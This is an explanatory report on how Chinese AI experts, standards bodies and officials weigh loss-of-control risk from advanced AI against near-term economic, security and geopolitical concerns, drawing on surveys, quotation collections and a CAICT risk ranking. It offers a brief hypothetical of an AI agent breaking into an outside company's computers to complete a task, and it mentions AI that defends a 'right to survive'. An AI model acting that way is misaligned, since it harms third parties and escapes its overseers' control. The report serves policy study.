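# How Chinese AI experts weigh long-term AI risks against near-term economic and geopolitical concerns

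## Who are China's AI governance experts, and which risks do they compare?

Computer scientists, public policy scholars, former diplomats and the technical staff of standards bodies all advise China's party and government on how to govern AI, and they disagree about what is most pressing. The leadership wants AI to revive an economy troubled by deflation and an ageing population. The United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips. Regulators have so far concentrated on politically sensitive content. Meanwhile, some of the country's best-known scientists warn that AI systems more capable than today's could escape human control. This report examines how these specialists rank the risks of future AI against the nearer concerns.

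A long-term risk is a harm that would come mainly from AI more capable than today's. The term doesn't refer to how many years away the harm is, and some people who worry about it think it is close. The main long-term risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. People who discuss it focus on frontier AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though speakers define it in different ways. A near-term concern is a pressure that people already feel, such as cyberattacks, harmful content, job losses, slow growth or a lack of advanced chips.

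Several near-term concerns come from the rivalry with Washington. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. US officials also accuse Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Many Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, release open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify because the trained parameters are public. This wins users abroad, but it also means that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

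Long-term and near-term risks overlap more than the definitions suggest. For example, an operator might set a technical exercise for an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, and the agent might break into an outside company's computers because the answer is stored there. The company would suffer a cyberattack, which is an immediate harm. The operator would face a small loss of control, because the agent did something that nobody told it to do and nobody stopped in time. Chinese standards drafters have run into this overlap. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter issue from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes a 90-page report on agents that sets out eleven threats, most of them everyday operational faults such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report's remedies include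 limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene. An expert who puts present harms first may therefore want some of the same safeguards as one who fears loss of control, and counting which experts use which phrase won't show that.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is also difficult to translate because it covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection from attackers and from threats to the state). English has a separate word for each, and the choice can matter to governments. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) opens with the example of Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chinese engineers use *anquan* for AI safety, AI security, functional safety and cybersecurity, although each field has its own idea of what goes wrong and who is responsible for it.

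*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares AI policy language in the United States, the European Union and China. *Anquan* ranks first among the Chinese terms on a measure of how central each term is to the network of terms around it. It ranks above "artificial intelligence", which occurs nearly twice as often (371 times against 196). *Anquan* is translated in the table as "safety", but it can also mean "security".

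The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a regulator and a scientist can both sincerely call for stronger AI *anquan* and mean different things. The regulator may mean that chatbots must not produce forbidden political content, while the scientist may mean that people must always be able to switch a system off. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) traces government thinking on "AI security" back to at least 2018, before the present international AI safety community had taken shape. It also explains that balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so almost everyone in Chinese policy has reason to endorse that balance. Their agreement on it is therefore very weak evidence that they share priorities. Chinese institutions sometimes give both meanings when they write in English. Secrss (2025), a Chinese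 cybersecurity site, reproduces a set of voluntary company pledges from July 2025 whose Chinese title uses *anquan* once where the English title has "Security and Safety".

"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is similarly ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the World AI Conference of July 2026, that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Analysts therefore took notice when Xi used a much less ambiguous term, *shikong* (失控, loss of control), at that conference.

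### Four groups of advisers

Officials turn to scientists mainly to learn what AI systems can do and how to test them. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, heads two institutes at Tsinghua University, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national AI governance committee and has briefed the UN Security Council. Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and argues that safety should advance in step with capability. People who measure capability for a living tend to rank dangers by how fast capability grows. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) records that when Yao listed the main risks of frontier AI at a meeting in July 2026, he named misuse, "long-horizon loss of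 control" and cognitive erosion, but not economic growth or chips.

Governance scholars, by contrast, work on turning goals into rules and institutions. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that he also chaired the body that published ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explains new official documents for Chinese readers. For such scholars, a risk has to be something an agency can monitor and respond to, so they favour questions about warning and emergency planning over predictions of when AGI will arrive.

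Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is the senior figure among the foreign-policy specialists. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao also work at CISS, and Cai Cuihong is at Fudan University in Shanghai. They study what China should propose to other states and what it can accept from Washington, so they consider AI risks together with international rivalry. In a February 2025 newspaper article presenting China's new AI safety body, Fu urged the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models, a field in which China is strong, against the warnings of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

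State technical bodies write the documents that companies must eventually follow. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, oversees National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models and runs the secretariat of an industry alliance with 1,439 member organisations, by SESEC's 2026 count. Bodies like these need risks they can define, grade and test, and they give heavy weight to how likely a risk is in the near future. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a CAICT report that acknowledges loss of control over AGI but gives it medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it is unlikely to happen soon.

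Advisers' responsibilities seem to shape how they rank the risks, but this is an inference from what they do and publish, and it has exceptions. Xue has signed statements on extreme risk with Yao. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned in July 2025 that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Company engineers also help draft standards, but they answer to employers with products to sell. Their views need separate treatment, as do those of the public.

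### How advice reaches decisions

Standards drafting is the route outsiders can follow most easily. The CAC guided the AI Safety Governance Framework, and for the second version, from September 2025, TC260 credits experts from government-linked institutes, universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) shows that TC260 moves quickly from such a document to technical standards. Four months after the first version, it had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. By September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting on a third version.

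An expert who gets a risk into the framework has a real chance of seeing it turned into engineering requirements. So far, however, present concerns have become requirements fastest. The standards that Sheehan and Singer cited as already in force cover the labelling of AI-generated content. The emergency-response guidelines that TC260 issued in September 2025 do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Membership in the drafting group may also give an expert more influence than fame does. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, much of the lively academic debate has little influence on policy, while the CAC keeps control of the subject through TC260.

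Reports by think tanks and universities influence policy less directly, by supplying phrases that leaders can adopt. In 2024 Xue was lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". In April 2025, Xi described AI as a potential "international public good". An anonymous author writing for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, finds it plausible that Xi's phrase came from Xue's circle, but shows that its meaning had changed. Xue meant that reducing AI's dangers benefits every country, while Xi was talking about sharing AI's benefits with developing countries, which is also a way of finding users for Chinese technology.

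The third route is a leadership briefing, and Xi used the phrase at the best-known one. On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI to the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. The Politburo holds these study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on one policy issue, and had devoted only one earlier session to AI, in October 2018. Xi spoke after the lecture. The state news agency's summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about self-reliance in chips and software, industrial applications, data and talent. Only one of the six paragraphs reporting Xi's speech is about risk. In it he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency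 response. Within a few paragraphs, he used "controllable" to describe both hardware and software that China controls itself and AI that behaves safely.

Zheng probably had less influence over the April Politburo session than the setting suggests. According to ChinaTalk, party officials choose the lecturer and work with him on the text, preparation can take three months and include as many as three rehearsals, and the purpose is usually to spread the leader's existing view. The lecture has not been published. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on the conference, notes that he had not previously spoken in public on frontier AI safety. Nothing on record shows that he gave the same warning in the April lecture. The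 session does show that Xi wanted the Politburo to hear about AI, and that by then the message included risk, though with much less emphasis than development.

### CnAISDA

Scientists, scholars and diplomats who worry about catastrophic risk gained a shared platform in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in public at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its origins go back to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and China signed the summit declaration. Singer and his colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe what followed. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists spoke favourably of China having its own institute. A month later the party leadership set the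 goal of an AI safety supervision system, without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward as the national institute. In November 2024 an international network of safety institutes met in San Francisco without China among its ten founding members.

The solution was a network, CnAISDA, which avoided choosing a winner. Its members are eight existing institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The inclusion of the last, an industrial-development body with little background in AI, surprised Singer and his colleagues, who suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.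 The network's name is similarly balanced, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA can speak for China abroad, bring foreign and Chinese specialists together, and lend its name to initiatives such as the company pledges that CAICT collects. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, confirmed in July 2025 that CnAISDA has government support. It has not shown that it can make a Chinese company submit a model for testing or delay a release. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in which Singer and his co-authors updated their earlier work in autumn 2025, reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own and was not set up to do significant research or evaluation independently. Some of its members do test models, but under their own names. Digital Policy Alert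 (2026) records that the national emergency response team, rather than CnAISDA, announced a state programme of AI cybersecurity testing in May 2026, under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies.

CnAISDA therefore falls awkwardly between official and unofficial diplomacy. Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments, and the participants can commit their states. It includes the AI talks that came out of the May 2026 summit between Xi and Donald Trump, which are the subject of Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, companies and former officials, who can speak more freely because they commit only themselves. CISS has long held such meetings with American think tanks. Yao helps to convene another series, the International Dialogues on AI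 Safety, and Tsinghua University reported that he signed its latest declaration in London in 2026. CnAISDA describes itself as representing China, but its best-known figures are academics and a retired diplomat. When they warn of catastrophe, a foreign government learns what some well-connected advisers believe, but it still has to ask the ministries what China will do.

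## What do surveys and public statements reveal about their views?

No representative survey of China's AI governance specialists appears to be public, so the share who rank loss of control above slow growth or a shortage of chips is unknown. Such a survey would be difficult to run because no register lists these specialists, they work across universities, ministries, standards bodies and companies, and many of them advise the government whose policies the questions would cover. The available evidence consists of a few polls of other groups and some collections of remarks by well-known experts, whose compilers chose which remarks to include.

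### Students and AI practitioners

The most detailed poll covers students, some of whom may become advisers. For *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. They used "Treehole" (树洞), a pair of online platforms, each open only to current students of its university, and paid respondents 3 to 20 yuan each. Checks on WeChat accounts and IP addresses kept out bots, outsiders and repeat answers. But the students chose whether to take part, so they were not a random sample even of the two universities.

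Eighty percent of these students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 17.32% agreed that it could eventually threaten the human race. When they ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intend) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. US adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked them a nearly identical question.

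The students ranked existential risk high among AI's own risks. Surveillance or loss of privacy came first, as the top choice of 26.64%, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation, inequality, political tension and bias. When Corvino and Li added up the full rankings instead of only the first choices, misinformation rose to second place and existential risk fell to third. The same students ranked AI last among threats to humanity, so citing only the ranking of threats or only the ranking of AI's risks would be misleading. The two answers are compatible, since a person can think that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and still count that among the worst things it could do.

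On the question most relevant to diplomacy, 60.7% of the students disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.68% agreed. (The article's summary gives 7% instead of 60.7%, apparently because some digits dropped out.) Some of those who disagreed may have thought that cooperation would make AI safe, and others that AI won't be safe with or without it. Disagreement is also an answer that the Chinese government would like, as is the 85.3% support for government regulation of AI. Corvino and Li identify these two questions as the politically sensitive ones and acknowledge that fear of repercussions may lead people to give acceptable answers. The students answered anonymously but had to provide their WeChat IDs to get paid. Polls in the United States also find strong support for regulation, which makes the Chinese figure more believable,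 though some students may still have held back.

*Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) comes closer to a survey of specialists, because some of its 566 respondents worked on AI models. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng Yi runs, held the anonymous online poll just after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Of the respondents, 27.39% supported the proposal, another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models, 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% thought a pause would not work.

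Opposition to a pause was higher among people who worked on large models, at 45.71%. Yet 81.43% of the same group wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Many practitioners therefore rejected the best-known proposal for slowing AI down while asking for binding rules. The evidence is thin, because both percentages are consistent with a group of only 70 people and the centre does not describe how it selected respondents. A "framework" could also cover almost anything, from privacy to forbidden content, so the 90.81% of all respondents who supported one may have had different dangers in mind.

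A year later, Corvino and Li asked the students about a pause and compared their answers with two American polls from 2023, one by the polling company YouGov and one by Rethink Priorities.

| Poll | Who answered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | 566 people across China | 33% | 31% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% |
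| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% |

The Americans appear much more supportive of a pause, although the questions differed. Respondents to the first Chinese poll could answer that a pause would have no effect, and almost a third did. The students in the second poll had no such option, so those who thought a pause would be futile had to oppose it or stay neutral. This alone could account for much of the difference in opposition between the two Chinese polls.

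For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers worldwide. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents who named the country where they work, 8%, or about 300 people, named China. In the survey's best-known result, only 3% of all respondents gave existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 7.1% for lost jobs.

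The 3% is a worldwide figure, and it probably understates concern about long-term risk. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and that category is close to what Chinese experts mean by loss of control. The question also asked only for the greatest worry, so the 3% leaves out researchers who ranked extinction second. The respondents in China had published in English and answered the questionnaire in English, so they may follow the Western debate more closely than their colleagues do.

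All three surveys are now dated. The last closed in July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek's success raised interest in advanced AI within China and two years before Xi spoke publicly about loss of control.

### The Chinese public

Surveys of the general public are more recent, and nearly all find that Chinese people are among the world's most optimistic about AI. In 2022, the polling company Ipsos found that 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. According to the Asterisk magazine article *China's Last Bus*, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the figures at more than 85% for China and less than 45% for the United States. The yearly Stanford report takes its opinion data from Ipsos and several other surveys. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the latest Ipsos survey again found China the most enthusiastic country in its region.

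Chinese state media publicise such numbers. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a short item from the state news agency, gives a figure of 69% without naming the survey. It attributes the optimism to AI's everyday usefulness, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. The figure is at least sixteen points below the one in the Stanford report for what sounds like the same question. The samples or the wordings must have differed considerably, and neither figure is precise to the nearest point.

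Chinese people who like AI also worry about it. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a 2025 report in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, in which 71.59% of young respondents were concerned about good jobs and the impact of AI, their second-biggest worry, after the cost of housing and living. In a separate survey of more than 3,000 internet users by the research institute of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which uses a nationally representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, proposes the term "vigilant trust" for this combination. It argues that trusting AI does not necessarily make people less aware of the risks.

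Polls showing optimism about AI don't establish that the public or experts consider long-term risk a low priority. These polls measure whether people think AI's benefits exceed its drawbacks, and a specialist could answer yes while believing that loss of control is the most serious drawback and needs urgent work. In the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's poll, 86.04% expected large models to be good for society, and even more wanted mandatory rules for them.

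A survey of specialists would also face language problems. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), which refers to the most capable current models rather than to how much AI changes the world. "AI safety" would be worse, because *anquan* is so broad that respondents with different dangers in mind could all tick "very important". The questions would need to name particular harms and make respondents choose between them, by dividing a budget or ranking a list. Only the students' rankings come close to this, and even that survey had no question in which students weighed extinction against economic growth or US export controls.

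Finally, specialists have more reason than students to be careful about what they say. A student risks little by calling surveillance the greatest danger of AI, but a professor who sits on a government committee might lose access for it. A company engineer might lose their job for calling a product uncontrollable. Private and public answers could differ considerably, and the available polls can't show by how much.

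### What collections of quotations can prove

Because the polls miss the specialists, people who write about Chinese views usually quote specialists directly. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, are unusually open about how they chose their quotations. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), used the results to find further search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and senior academics who advise them. Durgin translated statements that had no English translation. They included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and they say they did not set out to describe the debate over how plausible such risks are.

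Wasil and Durgin conclude that experts in both countries are concerned about AGI, intelligence explosions (AI that improves itself faster and faster) and systems that escape human control. Their method could hardly have led to another conclusion, because it left out people who dismiss these risks. An economist who thinks AGI is a distraction from industrial policy would probably not write about "alignment", and if she did, her dismissal would not qualify for the collection. The collection proves that some senior Chinese figures take extreme risks seriously, which is useful because some Americans doubt it, but it can't show how many do. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who speak of existential risk as an "influential minority". This may well be right, but the quotations don't establish that they are a minority.

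Many of the quotations are also conditional. Scientists at Peking University wrote that if an intelligence explosion occurs, the default result will be catastrophic. The cybersecurity scholar Fang Binxing wrote about what would follow if AI systems came to defend a right to survive. Someone could believe either statement whether they put the probability of the condition at one in ten or one in a million. Such warnings indicate how severe a disaster could be, but ranking it against other concerns also depends on how likely it is, how soon it could come and what else needs attention.

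*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that advocates an international halt to the race for superintelligence. Its July edition collects statements that demonstrate, in its words, a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". It gives references for them but does not explain how MIRI searched or what it left out. Seven of the twelve entries concern Chinese officials or documents that the government issued or signed. The other five concern CnAISDA and individual scholars. Zeng Yi, who is unusually outspoken, figures in four of those five, so the list is weaker evidence of broad agreement among scientists than a quick reading may suggest.

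The choice of passages to quote matters as much as the choice of people. MIRI quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, on preventing risks and on supporting an international institution to govern AI. Wasil and Durgin also quote the support for an institution, but they include a call to share AI knowledge, make technology available on open-source terms and let every country benefit. Leaving out those lines about access and development makes the document look far more like a safety proposal than it is.

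In another entry in the memo, MIRI writes that Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, the three best-known leaders of CnAISDA, have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. It quotes Zeng and Yao to that effect, but its only quotation from Xue is a complaint that regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented. The claim about Xue has some basis, since he has signed statements on extreme risk. But signing a joint statement is weaker evidence of a person's priorities than raising the subject unprompted, and MIRI treats the two alike.

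MIRI also records that Zeng signed the 2023 call for a pause. It does not mention that leading Chinese technology companies opposed one in the same week, as China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) reported. The omission is understandable because the memo is about willingness to coordinate, but both facts are needed to show how Chinese experts and companies divided over the pause. A poll by Zeng's own centre is also relevant, since only about a third of respondents agreed with him.

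One expert's public statements can support opposite conclusions, depending on which are quoted. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in an online newsletter, follows three senior scientists over several years. One of them, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. He has also called the unreliability of AI an immediate worry and pointed to biased algorithms and faked videos. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the call for a pause in 2023 but later argued that it was better to speed up defences than to slow AI down.

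A more reliable collection would start from a fixed list of people, such as everyone who helped draft the AI Safety Governance Framework, and record everything each of them had said about AI over a set period. It would then include people who never mentioned loss of control. Neither Wasil and Durgin nor MIRI attempted this, and it would take a lot of work. Without such a collection, a quotation is best treated as evidence about the person who said it, on that date and in that setting.

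### Do the speakers mean it?

Some Americans doubt that the Chinese debate is real. Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China. He was more worried that the United States would hold itself back. A more cynical view is that Chinese experts talk about safety for foreign audiences, to make China look responsible while its developers carry on regardless. If that were true, the American government would gain nothing by making concessions in return for Chinese concern.

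Logogram quotes Mahnken and disputes both versions. Most of the statements it gathers were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. A campaign to fool foreigners would have needed to reach them, and these statements would mainly have made Chinese readers worry about AI. Some also date from years ago. In 2015, Huang published an article on machine intelligence surpassing the human brain, and in 2021 he and six co-authors wrote a paper on the safety of AGI. Both appeared before ChatGPT and before governments held summits on the subject, so there was little foreign audience to impress.

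Logogram's reply is a good answer to the claim that the whole debate is staged, but it doesn't apply equally well to every statement. Most of the entries in MIRI's memo come from events with foreigners present, including the World Economic Forum in Davos, the UN Security Council, the Bletchley Park summit and a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders. A sceptic could accept the reply and still discount much of the memo. Other statements reach both Chinese and foreign audiences. In February 2026 a commentator from *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng about the dangers of superintelligence, and the interview appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

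Speaking to a domestic audience doesn't prove sincerity either. Logogram itself says it is plausible that some experts comment on AI safety to be seen among the world's farsighted technologists, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress AI's dangers. Prominent people sometimes repeat a message because officials asked them to. Few of them will publicly contradict the party once it has settled its position, although they have considerable freedom before then.

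The date of a statement affects how useful it is as evidence of what an expert believes. When Huang wrote about these questions in 2015 and 2021, he wasn't echoing any well-known official line on loss of control. An expert who warns of it today is agreeing with Xi, who called in July 2026 for measures to prevent it. That expert may be sincere, but readers can no longer tell from the statement whether it reflects belief or obedience. Censorship may hide disagreement in both directions. Someone who thinks China should stop building frontier models has good reason to keep quiet, and since July, so does someone who thinks loss of control is nonsense.

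Research spending is harder to fake than speeches, so it is better evidence of how far an expert's concern about AI risk goes. Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai supports one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers, which is consistent with his public statements. Huang has called for investment in responding to risk to match the passion for development, yet his academy has not produced much safety research, according to Logogram. He may still be sincere, since he may not control the academy's budget and has himself doubted that such a balance is achievable.

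### How Chinese media cover Western warnings

Chinese reporting on Western writing about AI risk is another kind of evidence, because editors and bloggers choose what to pass on. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays that expect superintelligent AI within a few years. They are Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. The last two received the most attention, each with more than 20 articles and probably over a million total readers. Six articles covered "Superintelligence Strategy", which is about how rival states might deter one another.

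Chinese writers covering "AI 2027" passed on its predictions of rapid progress and its fear that people would lose control, usually without arguing for or against them. AI Frontiers classes 85% of the sources as neutral and describes the general pattern as serious and sympathetic. "Sympathetic" may be too generous, since a writer who only wants a dramatic story could also write a neutral summary. Readers were divided. On Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site, one user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels are already over a cliff. Others there dismissed "AI 2027" as half science fiction and resented its treatment of China.

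Most of what the sources left out concerned China. Competition with the United States is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% of those on Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of that essay but omitted the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". "AI 2027" describes a race in which Chinese intelligence steals an American company's model. AI Era, a popular technology account, summarised it with a timeline that left out all the Chinese events but kept the dates for automated programming, AGI and AI that outperforms human researchers.

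Cautious writers and editors probably made the cuts without orders from above. All four essays are freely accessible in mainland China, and some outlets did discuss the passages on China. Commercial taste may also have played a part, as AI Frontiers suggests that readers of technology news are more interested in new capabilities than in geopolitics. AI Frontiers published the study in May 2026, two months before Xi's speech on loss of control, and concluded that the state had no coherent line on transformative AI at that time.

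The omissions affect how Chinese readers of the summaries rank the risks. The Western essays discuss loss of control and national rivalry together, and their authors often disagree about which should take priority, but the summaries largely leave out the rivalry. Readers can learn that Amodei fears powerful AI without learning that he also supports the export controls on chips for China. Governance specialists can read the English originals, so they are less likely to have missed this, but the officials and company managers they need to persuade may know only the summary.

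## How do Chinese official texts rank long-term AI risks?

A CAICT report published on 24 November 2025 gives the clearest official ranking of AI risks. It put loss of control over AGI in the second-lowest of four groups, according to Concordia AI's summary. China's top leaders don't publish such rankings. Xi Jinping and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, both described AI's dangers in 2026, but readers have to infer their priorities from the order in which they list the dangers and the attention they give each one.

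### CAICT's criteria

CAICT uses three criteria: how much harm a risk would do, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

| Priority | Which risks belong there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely, and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly low severity, but likely, with mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
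| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Limited in scope, or yet to threaten the physical world | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

Although CAICT considers loss of control far more severe than a data leak, it ranks the data leak higher because two of its three criteria favour risks that already exist. AGI has not arrived, so its technology counts as immature. That immaturity is also the main reason loss of control seems unlikely soon, so CAICT comes close to counting the same fact twice.

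The ranking is of governance priorities, which may partly explain this. A ministry can order chatbot companies to fix their data leaks this year, but it can't give an equivalent order about AGI. CAICT does want long-term monitoring of loss of control, and technical preparation for it as AI becomes more capable. A scientist who thinks the research should start now could support both and still object to the label.

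CAICT gives no examples for its highest group, so we have to guess in part which risks it considers most urgent. Tests in the same report suggest that cyberattacks are one of them. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated two of them high-risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. Anyone can download these models today, so the risk seems to meet every condition for the top group.

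The report does not discuss or rank chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's own head had warned about them in public. Three days later, the State Council Information Office issued a central government white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". But its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI suggests that chemicals may have been included because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. If so, the mention of chemicals reflects recent work the government could report, and does not show that Beijing worries about AI-designed chemicals but not about AI-designed viruses.

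### How the time horizon changes the result

The priority of loss of control depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. As an illustration in which all the numbers are invented, suppose that a risk's priority is its likelihood multiplied by its severity. Chatbot services suffer one major data leak a year, and each leak does 10 points of harm. Loss of control would do 10,000 points of harm, and its probability is 0.1% over the next three years and 5% over the next fifteen. Loss of control then scores 10 against 30 for data leaks over three years, but 500 against 150 over fifteen.

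| Assumptions | Data leaks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Next 3 years | 3 × 10 = 30 | 0.1% × 10,000 = 10 |
| Next 15 years | 15 × 10 = 150 | 5% × 10,000 = 500 |
| Next 3 years, with loss of control ten times as severe | 3 × 10 = 30 | 0.1% × 100,000 = 100 |

Data leaks have three times the priority of loss of control over three years, but loss of control has more than three times the priority of leaks over fifteen. The order reverses because the example assumes that loss of control becomes more likely as AI becomes more capable. If its yearly probability never changed, the total would reach only about 0.5% over fifteen years, giving it 50 points against 150 for leaks, which also add up over time. Two experts who agree about how dangerous AI is today could therefore rank the risks in opposite orders because they expect different rates of progress.

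Severity can also reverse the order, as the last row shows. Someone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone will choose a far larger number than someone who imagines a month of power grid problems. This is a weakness of the method, because with a large enough severity, even a very improbable disaster outranks every ordinary problem. A ministry that reasoned this way might never fix data leaks.

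The probabilities are the hardest part. In the three-year case, the two risks tie when the probability of loss of control is 0.3%, so the ranking depends on whether the true figure is 0.1% or 0.3%, which nobody can tell. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance published in January, acknowledges that the probability of job losses from AI, or of its use in biological and chemical weapons, is difficult to calculate.

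CAICT's third criterion, technological maturity, could push loss of control down again, even over a longer time horizon, because it could give less weight to risks from future technology. Concordia AI doesn't give a formula for combining the criteria, but if each score were also multiplied by maturity, for example 1 for chatbots and 0.2 for AGI, the fifteen-year score for loss of control would fall from 500 to 100, below the 150 for leaks.

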